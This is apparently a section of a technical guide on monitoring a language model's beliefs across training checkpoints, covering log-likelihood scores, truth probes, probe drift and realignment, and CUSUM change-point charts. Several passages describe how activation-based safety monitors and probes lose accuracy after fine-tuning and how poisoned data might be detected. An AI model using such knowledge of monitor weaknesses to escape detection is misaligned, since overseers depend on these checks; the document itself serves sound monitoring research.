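Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, takes several further precautions. The study compares six open base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. For each answer, Laubrock added up the probabilities of the spellings with and without a leading space before taking the logarithm. The calculation included the probability that the word ends there, so that longer words with the same beginning would not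 count. Laubrock asked every question twice, once with the options in each order, and averaged the scores. If the two answers have a total probability of only 2%, their ratio compares two things the model would hardly ever write, so Laubrock also recorded this total and left any condition where it fell below 30% out of the main comparisons.

The order of the options can greatly change a model's answers. The OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with one order and for none with the other. The wording of the prompt also matters. With the original prompt, post-training made models worse at telling the two kinds of text apart in 14 of 18 comparisons, but only 8 of the 18 showed a decline with each of the three prompts that Laubrock tried.

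A monitor should therefore average over several wordings and use the same ones at every checkpoint. In this invented example, four wordings of the Canberra question give very different scores, but the scores fall by similar amounts.

| Wording | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | 1.7 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Question: What is Australia's capital? Answer: | 2.6 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
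| Australia's parliament meets in the capital, | 3.1 | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| Of Sydney and Canberra, Australia's capital is | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

Each wording has its own fairly constant offset, which disappears when one column is subtracted from the other. The fall of 0.7 therefore has a standard error of 0.13, calculated from the four changes. Treating the columns as unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 0.79, too large to distinguish the fall from noise. Replacing even one wording halfway through a run would bring its offset back into the comparison.

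A count of correct answers would miss most of this fall, because the score crosses zero only at the last wording. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, and only the continuous scores showed how its preferences differed from text to text.

### When answers change for other reasons

A log-likelihood difference can change a lot without any change in the fact it is supposed to track. In Laubrock's clearest example, models had to label statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false. Laubrock measured how well the answers separated true statements from false ones using d′, which is roughly the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model is guessing, and a negative d′ means false statements score higher on average than true ones.

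For the OLMo 2 base model, d′ on the negated geography statements was 0.80. It rose to 3.36 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For Apertus, another open model, it rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could register. Both models had classified the plain versions of the statements almost perfectly from the start, and a probe could separate the true negated statements from the false ones at every stage. A monitor built on these questions would therefore have reported a large change in beliefs about geography, although the change was mostly in how the models handled negation.

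Post-training can also spread scores further apart. Among texts of the same kind, the scores in Laubrock's authorship task had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. If every score doubles, a statement at 3.0 moves to 6.0 even though its position relative to the others hasn't changed. It seems wise to start a new baseline whenever training enters a new stage, and to prefer questions that the model completes with a name or number over true-or-false questions.

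### What a linear probe measures

Training a truth probe takes a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements. Researchers record the activations at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over several. They usually standardize each activation, subtracting its mean and dividing by its SD, so that those with large values don't dominate. The weights w and an offset b then come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels:

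probe score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Testing the probe requires statements unlike those it was trained on. For example, if the training set contains "Bokaro is in India", the test set should not contain the false version, "Bokaro is in China".

The logistic function converts the score into a probability, so a score of 2.0 becomes 88%. If the probe is well calibrated, this means that about 88% of training statements with similar scores were labeled "true", not that the model is 88% confident. A probe trained on easy statements can give extreme scores to obscure ones, and its probabilities depend on the share of true statements in its training set.

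Even an accurate probe may not have found belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two published methods of reading truth from activations and found that they failed to generalize in basic ways, for example to negated statements. They also raise a conceptual objection that better training would not necessarily remove. In most collections of statements, the true ones are also the ones that most people believe, or that appear most often in print, so a probe can score well by picking up any of these properties, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

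Laubrock's results include an example of the first problem. A probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked negated statements the wrong way round in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. Apparently it had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". A probe trained the same way on the fine-tuned models ranked the negated statements correctly (0.69 and 3.05). The same training method therefore produced classifiers for two different properties at two checkpoints of the same model.

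In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate, at least on subjects the model has learned about. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. Training the probe on statements together with their negations helps with coherence. Testing it on subjects or sentence types absent from its training data helps check uniformity.

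Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, ran a test of this second kind, although for moral judgements rather than truth. The sentences came in four types. In one, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent or a guilty prisoner. A probe trained on three types classified the fourth with 85% accuracy, while a classifier that used only the words reached 60%, so the probe had evidently picked up more than vocabulary. Such a test can't separate truth from popular opinion, however, unless the test set includes widely believed falsehoods. Testing the fourth condition, use, requires altering the activations and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

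A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't track truth. One that responds to what people commonly write may still detect poisoned data, because poisoning changes what the training text commonly says, but it would be a poor choice for detecting changes in beliefs that few documents mention. If a probe relies mainly on the wording of the statement, its score will hardly change, because the wording is identical at every checkpoint.

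### When the representation moves and the belief stays

A frozen probe applies the same weights to every checkpoint, but training changes the activations, so the probe's scores can change even when the model's beliefs don't. The most systematic test of this is a study of safety monitors, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained linear probes on two open models to detect four properties of a prompt: harmful content, high stakes, personal information, and requests the model ought to refuse. Duan then applied the unchanged probes to updated versions of the models, in 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer, type of update and training sample.

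The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). After quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory, only 1–3% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, depending on the type of quantization. After fine-tuning, 43–54% lost that much, and one in seven fell below 0.70. The information was mostly still in the updated models. In 42 combinations that Duan examined further, new probes trained on those models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

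*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares frozen and refitted probes on a model trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probes read which word the prompt had paired with a given name. During training, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for probes refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. The remaining loss could have occurred because the model no longer encoded the information, or because it encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Elsewhere in the paper, a refitted probe shows no clear trend during this kind of training, so the smaller decline may not be reliable. The pairings were also new in each prompt, which makes them less stable than facts stored in the parameters.

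Drift can be much faster. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Again the information had survived. Dingeto fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the old and new models' activations on the same inputs, and with this map the old probes worked as well as before in all nine cases. A map limited to rotation recovered about half of the drift, and full recovery also required some stretching or skewing. The training experiments used synthetic tasks and a 160-million-parameter model, so larger models may drift at a different rate.

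### Why some probes survive

Other studies found that probes trained on an earlier model kept working well on later ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one a chat model and the other trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

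Much of this follows from geometry. If the positive and negative examples form two round clouds of equal size, and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the separation along a frozen probe falls to cos θ times its original value. In the following table, the clouds start 3 SDs apart.

| Rotation | Separation kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.98 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.97 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.86 |
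| 80° | 17% | 0.64 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

A 30° rotation barely affects AUC, but a rotation close to 90° makes the probe useless. Tsatsos's probes kept even more separation than this on the reasoning models (88–98%), perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

The property being measured also matters, and on this point Duan and Tsatsos agree more than their headline results suggest. In Duan's study, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with only 8% of the probes for requests that deserve refusal. Duan built the refusal probes from XSTest, a prompt collection that Tsatsos also used. Duan's study therefore averages over fragile and robust probes, while Tsatsos's mainly tests a robust one. Nobody seems to have measured how robust truth probes are during pretraining.

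A third factor is where the probe reads the activations. Laubrock trained probes on each base model and tested them on its final version, and vice versa. At the text's own tokens, the probes lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at any depth. At the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found a similar contrast during reinforcement learning. A probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUC of 0.93 at the output token, but was near chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. Probes for reasoning errors stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 checkpoints. These results favour reading the activations at the statement's own tokens. Position can't explain everything, since Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost more than those reading the end of the prompt.

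Laubrock also standardized each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own means and SDs, so these probes weren't strictly frozen. This step takes little compute and removes any shift or stretch that affects each activation separately, which may have helped the probes transfer.

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test of transfer in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They trained a small neural network to predict, from OLMo 3's activations, whether the model would solve a given problem. A network trained at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.76 at that checkpoint and 0.75 at the last one, over a million steps later. Linear probes, by contrast, averaged only 0.58 even on the checkpoint they were trained on. Some of the network's stability may come from the problems, because hard ones tend to stay hard throughout training.

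Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a steady AUC is not enough for monitoring. They added random noise to a checkpoint's parameters, which reduced the model's true success rate from 0.50 to 0.29. The predictor still ranked the problems fairly well, with AUC falling only from 0.79 to 0.76, but it missed most of the decline. The predicted success rate fell from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third as far as the true rate.

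The same distinction appears in Tsatsos's results. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. When applied unchanged to the reasoning models, they flagged 38–68%, although AUC on this set changed by at most 0.042. The probes still ranked the prompts about as well, but the general level of the scores had shifted. A filter's owner can correct for this by moving the threshold, but a change-point monitor tracks the level of each score over time. If all 1,000 scores in the running example moved up together, AUC would stay the same and the monitor could raise 1,000 false alarms.

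### Frozen, refitted or realigned

There are three ways to use a probe on a new checkpoint, and each has its own blind spots.

| Probe | Method at a new checkpoint | Changes it can miss | False alarms it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Apply the old weights to the new activations | Those that the model encodes in directions the old weights ignore | Many scores move together as the representation drifts |
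| Refitted | Train new weights on the same labelled statements | Those that also affect the training statements, because the labels pull the probe back | Scores jump because the new fit differs by chance or has picked up another property |
| Realigned | Map the new activations back to the old ones, then apply the old weights | Those that the map has absorbed | Scores move for statements unlike the text used to fit the map |

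Refitting a probe to correct for drift adds noise. Reblitz-Richardson trained the same moral probe four times at each checkpoint, changing only how the sentences were split between training and testing. Two of the four series first reached 70% accuracy at step 4,000 and the other two at step 7,000. A monitor relying on one of these series could misdate a change by 3,000 steps.

Refitted probes also have no fixed unit. The size of the weights depends on how cleanly the two classes separate and on how strongly the fitting procedure penalizes large weights. One remedy is to place each score between those of the control statements, which are statements not expected to change:

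relative score = (probe score − average for false controls) / (average for true controls − average for false controls).

On the relative scale, the average false control scores 0 and the average true control scores 1. Suppose the false controls' raw scores average −4.0, the true ones average 4.0, and a monitored statement scores 2.0. Its relative score is 6.0/8.0, or 0.75. At a later checkpoint, the controls average −3.5 and 2.5, and the statement has dropped to 1.0. Its raw score has halved, but its relative score, 4.5/6.0, is still 0.75. This also works for frozen probes, provided the drift affects controls and monitored statements alike. The controls should not be in the probe's training set, since every refit would then push the scores of true and false controls apart again.

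Realignment has the best record so far for repairing probes. Duan fitted maps from the updated models' activations back to the original models' activations, using unlabelled prompts that were not used to train or test the probes. Of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair, and the maps repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. But the fragile personal-information probes returned to AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

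Realignment can erase the belief changes that a monitor is meant to detect. With 4,096 activations per layer, an affine map has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. If developers fit it to 4,097 texts or fewer, it can generally reproduce the old activations on those texts exactly, whatever the model has learned since. If those texts include the monitored statements, the map will erase any change in the model's beliefs about them. Fitting the map to many thousands of unrelated texts, with a penalty on complexity, makes this unlikely for a single belief. The map could still remove a general change in how the model represents true and false statements, and neither Duan nor Dingeto tested for that.

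Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid the map in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. If training rotates all the activations together, the angles stay the same, so a probe trained on them is unaffected. They report that such probes hold up better than standard ones when a model is updated. The probes also transfer between unrelated models, but unevenly. When the task was to identify the correct answer to a question, average AUC stayed at about 0.96 on one two-choice test and fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on another. The stretching and skewing that Dingeto found would change the angles, and the anchors' meaning to the model can also change.

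On this evidence, it is reasonable to use the log-likelihood difference as the main score and the output of a frozen probe, relative to controls, as a second. If the two disagree, refitting and realigning the probe on stored activations should help show why.

### When probe accuracy stops moving

Accuracy is a poor measure to monitor, even when the probe is sound, because it can level off early in training. Reblitz-Richardson applied probes to 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of a small OLMo 2 model. A probe that separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there, so its accuracy did not reveal any later change in the representation.

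Accuracy can barely change even when separation changes a lot, because accuracy is capped at 100% while separation has no upper limit. With two equal, bell-shaped groups and a threshold halfway between them, accuracy is 99.9% when the gap is 6 SDs and 97.7% when it is 4 SDs, so a representation could lose a third of its separation while accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy is also an average over statements, so it would barely change if a single belief did.

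Reblitz-Richardson instead proposes measuring how much random noise the activations can take before accuracy drops below 60%. This noise tolerance kept falling long after accuracy had levelled off, from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of that decline reflected the size of the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to activation size, the tolerance changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0. The unscaled figures are therefore weak evidence that the encoding itself was still changing.

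A fine-tuning experiment provides somewhat better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the model on fables, ordinary prose, or repeated moral assertions such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy was 74–75% for all three afterwards, but noise tolerance, corrected for scale, was lower for the model trained on assertions (1.37) than for the other two (1.75 and 1.87). The confidence interval for the difference between the assertions and fables models only just excluded zero, so the experiment shows that accuracy can hide a change but not how large such changes usually are.

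A belief monitor doesn't need noise tolerance for each statement. It can record the statement's own relative score, which has no ceiling at 100%.

### A recipe

Each monitored item needs a true answer and a competing answer that the model could plausibly come to prefer. Before training begins, or at the first checkpoint of a new stage, developers should check that the model gives the two answers together a reasonable share of the probability, and rewrite the prompt if it doesn't.

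More wordings reduce noise, but only up to a point. Part of the variation in a score comes from the wording and part from the checkpoint itself, since each update nudges the model slightly. If the two parts are independent,

SD of the average score = √(checkpoint SD² + wording SD² / number of wordings).

Here the wording SD measures fluctuations around each wording's usual offset. If it is 0.6 and the checkpoint SD is 0.4, the overall SD is 0.72 with one wording, 0.50 with four and 0.44 with twelve. Adding more wordings can't bring it below 0.40. Four to six therefore seems a sensible start, with each order of the options used equally often in any wording that lists them. The standard error across wordings leaves out checkpoint variation, so on its own it makes the score look more precise than it is, and the baseline SD has to come from repeated checkpoints.

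Control statements should resemble the monitored ones in subject, length, format and how well the model knows them. For 1,000 monitored items, 200 controls would be reasonable, each in a true and a false version. A few pairs about invented places or people are also useful, because the data supports neither answer, so a shift there suggests a change in how the model answers questions. Some ordinary facts will change anyway, as Gottesman and colleagues found with Wikipedia, so the median of the controls is a safer measure of their shared trend than the mean. Tsatsos used controls in a similar way, building 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". In the reasoning models, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, which showed that the rotation was not specific to safety.

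At each checkpoint, developers should store:

- the log probability of both answers for every wording, not just the difference, because a falling score can mean a weaker true answer or a stronger false one
- the total probability of the two answers
- the activations at the statement's tokens, averaged, for one or two layers fixed in advance
- the training step, the stage of training and the learning rate
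- the exact prompts, software version, numerical precision and type of processor.

The last item can matter more than it seems. When Laubrock ran the same model on two generations of Nvidia chip, some individual scores differed by as much as 0.10. That is a fifth of the baseline SD in the running example, so switching hardware partway through a run would look like a small change-point in every affected series. Rescoring one old checkpoint on the new machines measures the offset.

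Storing the activations takes little space. With 1,200 items, four wordings and two versions of each, there are 9,600 statements. At 4,096 activations per statement and two bytes per activation, one layer takes about 79 megabytes per checkpoint, or about 16 gigabytes for all 200 checkpoints. Keeping the activations lets developers refit or realign a probe after an alarm without reloading the old models.

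## Running a CUSUM chart on one belief

CUSUM keeps a running sum of the evidence of a change. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. To apply it to a belief score, developers store one number between checkpoints and update it with a line of arithmetic. They have to decide how large a fall in the score to look for and how often they can tolerate a false alarm.

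### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

As in the running example, x is a statement's fall from its baseline in SDs, normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1 until something changes. Suppose that after a change it has mean d and the same SD. The likelihood ratio is the probability density of a reading after the change, f₁(x), divided by its density before the change, f₀(x). Its logarithm is

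log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] = x²/2 − (x − d)²/2 = d(x − d/2).

Readings above d/2 are evidence of a change, and readings below it are evidence against one. If d = 1, a reading of 2.1 contributes 1.6, which means it is about five times (e^1.6) as likely after the change as before.

If developers knew when the change might have begun, they could add up the contributions since then. As they don't, they can try every possible starting checkpoint and keep the largest total. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that this search needs only one update per reading, because each new reading adds the same amount to every candidate total. After division by d, the update is

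S = max(0, previous S + x − k), where k = d/2.

S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen limit, h. With d = 1 and h = 5, an alarm requires a likelihood ratio above e^5, or about 148.

The table shows a CUSUM with k = 0.5 for a statement whose score normally averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The belief weakens from the fourth checkpoint onwards.

| Checkpoint | Score | x | x − k | S |
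|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.20 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.1 |

With h = 5, the alarm comes at checkpoint 6, the third reading after the change. No reading has crossed the 3 SD limit, and the model still gives the true answer about 16 times the probability of the false one.

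The same derivation works for scores that aren't normally distributed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the version for counts. Suppose developers record how many of ten wordings produce the wrong answer, errors are independent across wordings, and the developers want to detect a rise in the error rate from its usual 5% to 20%. At each checkpoint, they add the number of wrong answers minus 1.1 to the running sum. Because the count takes only whole values, they can't set the false-alarm rate exactly.

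### Why the sum restarts at zero

While nothing has changed, each reading lowers the sum by k on average. Without the reset, a sum with k = 0.5 would average −50 after 100 such checkpoints. A fall of 1 SD would then raise it by only 0.5 per checkpoint, so it would take about 110 checkpoints to reach 5, but the run in the example has only 100 left. With the reset, the same change takes about ten checkpoints to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, also notes that older versions of the chart reacted more slowly because they kept their whole history in the sum.

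Subtracting k also matters because a plain sum of the readings has no downward pull, and its SD grows with the square root of the number of readings. After 100 checkpoints the SD is 10, so the sum would be above 5 in about 31% of series in which nothing had changed.

The resets also give a rough date for the change. Bourazas estimates that it began at the reading after the last zero, which in the worked series is checkpoint 3, one checkpoint before the actual change. The size of the fall is roughly k + S/N, where N is the number of readings since the last zero. In this series it is 0.5 + 5.1/4, or 1.8 SD, which is the average of those four readings.

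Both estimates can be quite inaccurate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through a simulated series whose average shifts by 1.3 SD at the eighth reading. The alarm comes at the twelfth reading, but the sum was last at zero at the first, so Bourazas's rule would date the change to the second, six readings too early. Including those earlier readings also reduces the estimated shift to 1.0 SD. Developers looking for the data that caused an alarm should therefore search some distance on both sides of the estimated date.

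### Watching both directions

To detect rises as well as falls, developers can run a second sum:

T = max(0, previous T − x − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. A fall in belief is usually the main concern for a well-known fact, while a rise matters more for a false statement, as when Nutter and colleagues' model came to treat the Tyrell Corporation as real.

A second sum adds a second source of false alarms. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of checkpoints until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the two sums combine as

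1/ARL of both = 1/ARL for falls + 1/ARL for rises.

Watching both directions with equal limits halves the ARL. According to Bourazas, a two-sided chart with an ARL of 200 needs an ARL of 400 on each side, which requires h = 4.17 when k = 0.5. A one-sided chart avoids this reduction, but a shift in the direction it doesn't watch delays its alarms. In one of Bourazas's examples, a shift of 0.25 SD in that direction lengthens the average wait for an alarm from 200 readings to about 970.

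### How the limit sets the false-alarm rate

The software company SAS publishes standard tables of average run lengths. These are its figures for two-sided charts with k = 0.5. The delays include the checkpoint that triggers the alarm and apply when S is zero as the change begins.

| Limit h | ARL | Delay for a shift of 0.5 SD | Delay for 1 SD | Delay for 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
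| 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising h by 1 makes the ARL about 2.7 times as long but adds only two checkpoints to the delay for a 1 SD shift. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas reproduces, shows why. For a one-sided chart,

ARL ≈ [e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives an ARL of 938, compared with 931 in the SAS table. Replacing k with k minus the size of the shift gives the detection delay, which for a 1 SD shift is 10.3 checkpoints, close to the table's 10.4. Before any shift, the exponential term dominates, so the ARL grows exponentially with h. After a shift larger than k, the exponent is negative and that term nearly vanishes, so the delay grows roughly linearly with b.

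An ARL of 465 may sound safe for a run of 200 checkpoints, but it is an average over very uneven waits. After the first few checkpoints, an unchanged series has roughly the same small chance of a false alarm at each one. The waits are therefore close to exponential:

chance of a false alarm within n checkpoints ≈ 1 − e^(−n/ARL).

With an ARL of 465, the chance of a false alarm within n = 200 readings is 35%. Simulations support the approximation. SigmaXL, another software vendor, reports a median wait of 255 readings for a chart with an ARL of about 370, and the formula gives 257.

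Developers can also start with the risk they will accept and choose a limit to match. The limits and delays below come from Siegmund's formula and the trend in the SAS table, again for a two-sided chart with k = 0.5.

| Chance of a false alarm in 200 checkpoints | ARL needed | Limit h | Delay for 1 SD | Delay for 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 465 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
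| 5% | 3,900 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 19,900 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 6.5 |

For a single belief, a limit of about 7 looks like a good choice. It reduces the chance of a false alarm from 35% to about 5% and delays detection of a 1 SD change by four checkpoints. With 980 unchanging statements, a 5% chance for each would mean about 49 false alarms, so monitoring many beliefs at once needs further safeguards.

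Simulation is a better way to set the limit when the readings aren't normally distributed. Developers can generate thousands of 200-checkpoint series that behave like the baseline, record the highest value of S in each, and choose an h that only 5% of the series exceed. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that automates this calibration for either a target ARL or a target false-alarm probability. The package's built-in "CUSUM" test uses a different statistic from Page's. It compares the averages before and after each candidate change-point, so it doesn't need a known baseline, and the limits in the tables above don't apply to it.

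### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM as a practical tool and didn't show that it was the best possible rule. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared rules that meet a minimum ARL by their average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable time and follows the least favourable readings. He proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the minimum possible as the required ARL grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM achieves the minimum exactly at every ARL.

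CUSUM's worst case is a change that begins when S is at zero, which is the situation the SAS table assumes. If S is already above zero, the alarm tends to come sooner.

Lorden's work also explains why extra protection against false alarms costs so little delay. While nothing has changed, a likelihood ratio that starts at any given checkpoint has an expected value of 1, so its chance of ever reaching a level A is at most 1/A. On average, false alarms therefore come no more often than once every A checkpoints, and setting A equal to the desired ARL is enough. (E-detectors extend this argument to cases where the distributions are not fully known.) After the change, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows steadily, by an average amount I per checkpoint. For long ARLs, this gives

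worst-case delay ≈ log(ARL) / I.

Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information each reading provides about the change. For a fall of d SD in normally distributed readings, I = d²/2, so it is 0.5 for a fall of 1 SD and 2 for a fall of 2 SD. No rule can improve on this rate of growth.

The formula predicts how fast the delay grows better than it predicts the delay itself. For a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, it gives a delay of 13.7 checkpoints for a 1 SD fall, compared with the actual 10.4. This is partly because the argument about A gives a loose lower bound on the ARL, 148, when the true value is 931. The formula also predicts that raising h from 5 to 6 adds 2.0 checkpoints, which matches the SAS table.

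Reducing noise in the score is a good way to speed up detection, because I depends on the square of d. Suppose a log-likelihood difference drops by 0.5. With one wording, the SD is 0.72, so the drop is 0.69 SD and each checkpoint provides 0.24 units of information. With four wordings, the SD is 0.50, so the drop is 1 SD and each checkpoint provides 0.50 units. The extra wordings roughly halve the delay for a given ARL, at least when the ARL is long.

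These results hold only if the readings are independent, developers know both distributions exactly, and the change is a lasting step of the size used to set k. Correlated checkpoints violate the first condition, and a poorly estimated baseline violates the second.

Developers can shorten the worst-case delay by starting S at h/2 instead of zero. This head start helps them find out quickly if an attempted fix has failed, for instance after they go back to an earlier checkpoint, remove suspect data and resume training. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a head start on a two-sided chart with h = 5 cuts the delay for a 1 SD shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the ARL falls only from 465 to 430. The faster response applies only to shifts present at the start.

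### Comparison with a 3 SD limit

A fair comparison between charts needs similar false-alarm rates. The table covers three two-sided CUSUM charts and a two-sided 3 SD limit, all with ARLs close to 370. The figures for the first and third CUSUM charts come from SAS, and those for the second come from Siegmund's formula and interpolation in the SAS table.

| Chart | ARL | Delay for 0.25 SD | 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SD | 3 SD |
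|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 368 | 84 | 29 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4.77 | 370 | 121 | 35 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 358 | 191 | 68 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 SD limit | 370 | 281 | 155 | 43.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

The middle CUSUM chart detects a 1 SD shift more than four times as fast as the 3 SD limit does, but the limit is slightly faster once the shift reaches 3 SD. Bourazas points out that a 3 SD limit is itself a CUSUM chart, with k = 3 and h = 0, so it is the best chart for a shift of 6 SD, which few developers would need a statistical method to notice.

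Many practitioners combine a CUSUM chart with a Shewhart limit on individual readings, so that very large shifts usually trigger an alarm at the first reading. Adding a 4 SD limit to a two-sided CUSUM chart with h = 5 reduces the in-control ARL only from 465 to about 450.

### Comparison with Shiryaev–Roberts

CUSUM keeps the largest total over all possible starting points. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, named after two statisticians who developed it in the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them instead. Its update is

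R = (1 + previous R) × f₁(x)/f₀(x),

starting from R = 0. For d = 1, the multiplier is e^(x − 0.5). In the worked series, R runs 0.7, 0.7, 2.5, 17.6, 55.8 and 420. A limit of 280 gives a one-sided ARL of about 500, so the alarm comes at the sixth reading. A CUSUM chart with the same ARL has h = 4.39 and would raise its alarm at the same point.

Shiryaev–Roberts is instead optimal when the change comes long after monitoring began and developers have restarted the procedure after each false alarm. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky calculated how much the choice matters in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009). These are the average delays they found at a one-sided ARL of about 500.

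| Size and timing of the shift | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD, at the start | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 1 SD, long after the start | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 SD, at the start | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| 0.5 SD, long after the start | 23.1 | 22.5 |

A difference of one checkpoint hardly matters when checkpoints sample training at arbitrary points. CUSUM seems the better default because S is measured in baseline SDs and its resets give a date for the change. Shiryaev–Roberts is more closely related to Bayesian methods. Halme and Koivunen explain that it is the limit of a Bayesian test as the assumed chance of a change at each checkpoint approaches zero.

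### Changes smaller than expected

A chart with k = 0.5 suits a shift of 1 SD. If the real shift is 0.25 SD, S still drifts downwards, by 0.25 per checkpoint, and only a series of readings that are high by chance can trigger an alarm. With h = 5, the SAS table gives an average wait of 139 checkpoints before an alarm, compared with 465 when nothing has changed. In a training run with 200 checkpoints, a monitor would often miss such a shift.

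Lowering k helps the chart detect small shifts but slows its response to large ones. A sensible approach is to set k to half the smallest fall worth investigating. Wang and Xie review two main alternatives for developers who can't choose a value. The first is to run several CUSUM charts with different values of k. Each additional chart adds false alarms, so all the limits have to rise.

The second is the generalized likelihood ratio, which estimates the size of the shift separately for each possible starting point. For normally distributed readings, the evidence for a change that began m readings ago is

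(sum of the last m readings)² / (2m).

At the sixth reading of the worked series, this value is 6.4 for a change that began at checkpoint 4 and 6.3 for one that began at checkpoint 3, so the method only narrowly picks the correct checkpoint. It needs its own, higher limit because it has more freedom to fit noise. It also must examine more starting points as the series grows. Wang and Xie treat this extra computation as a serious drawback for long data streams, but it is trivial for a 200-checkpoint run.

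### Gradual changes

If a belief fades gradually, the first part of the decline adds nothing to S on average, because x is still below k. For a steady fall of r SD per checkpoint and readings without noise, the alarm comes after about

k/r + √(2h/r) checkpoints.

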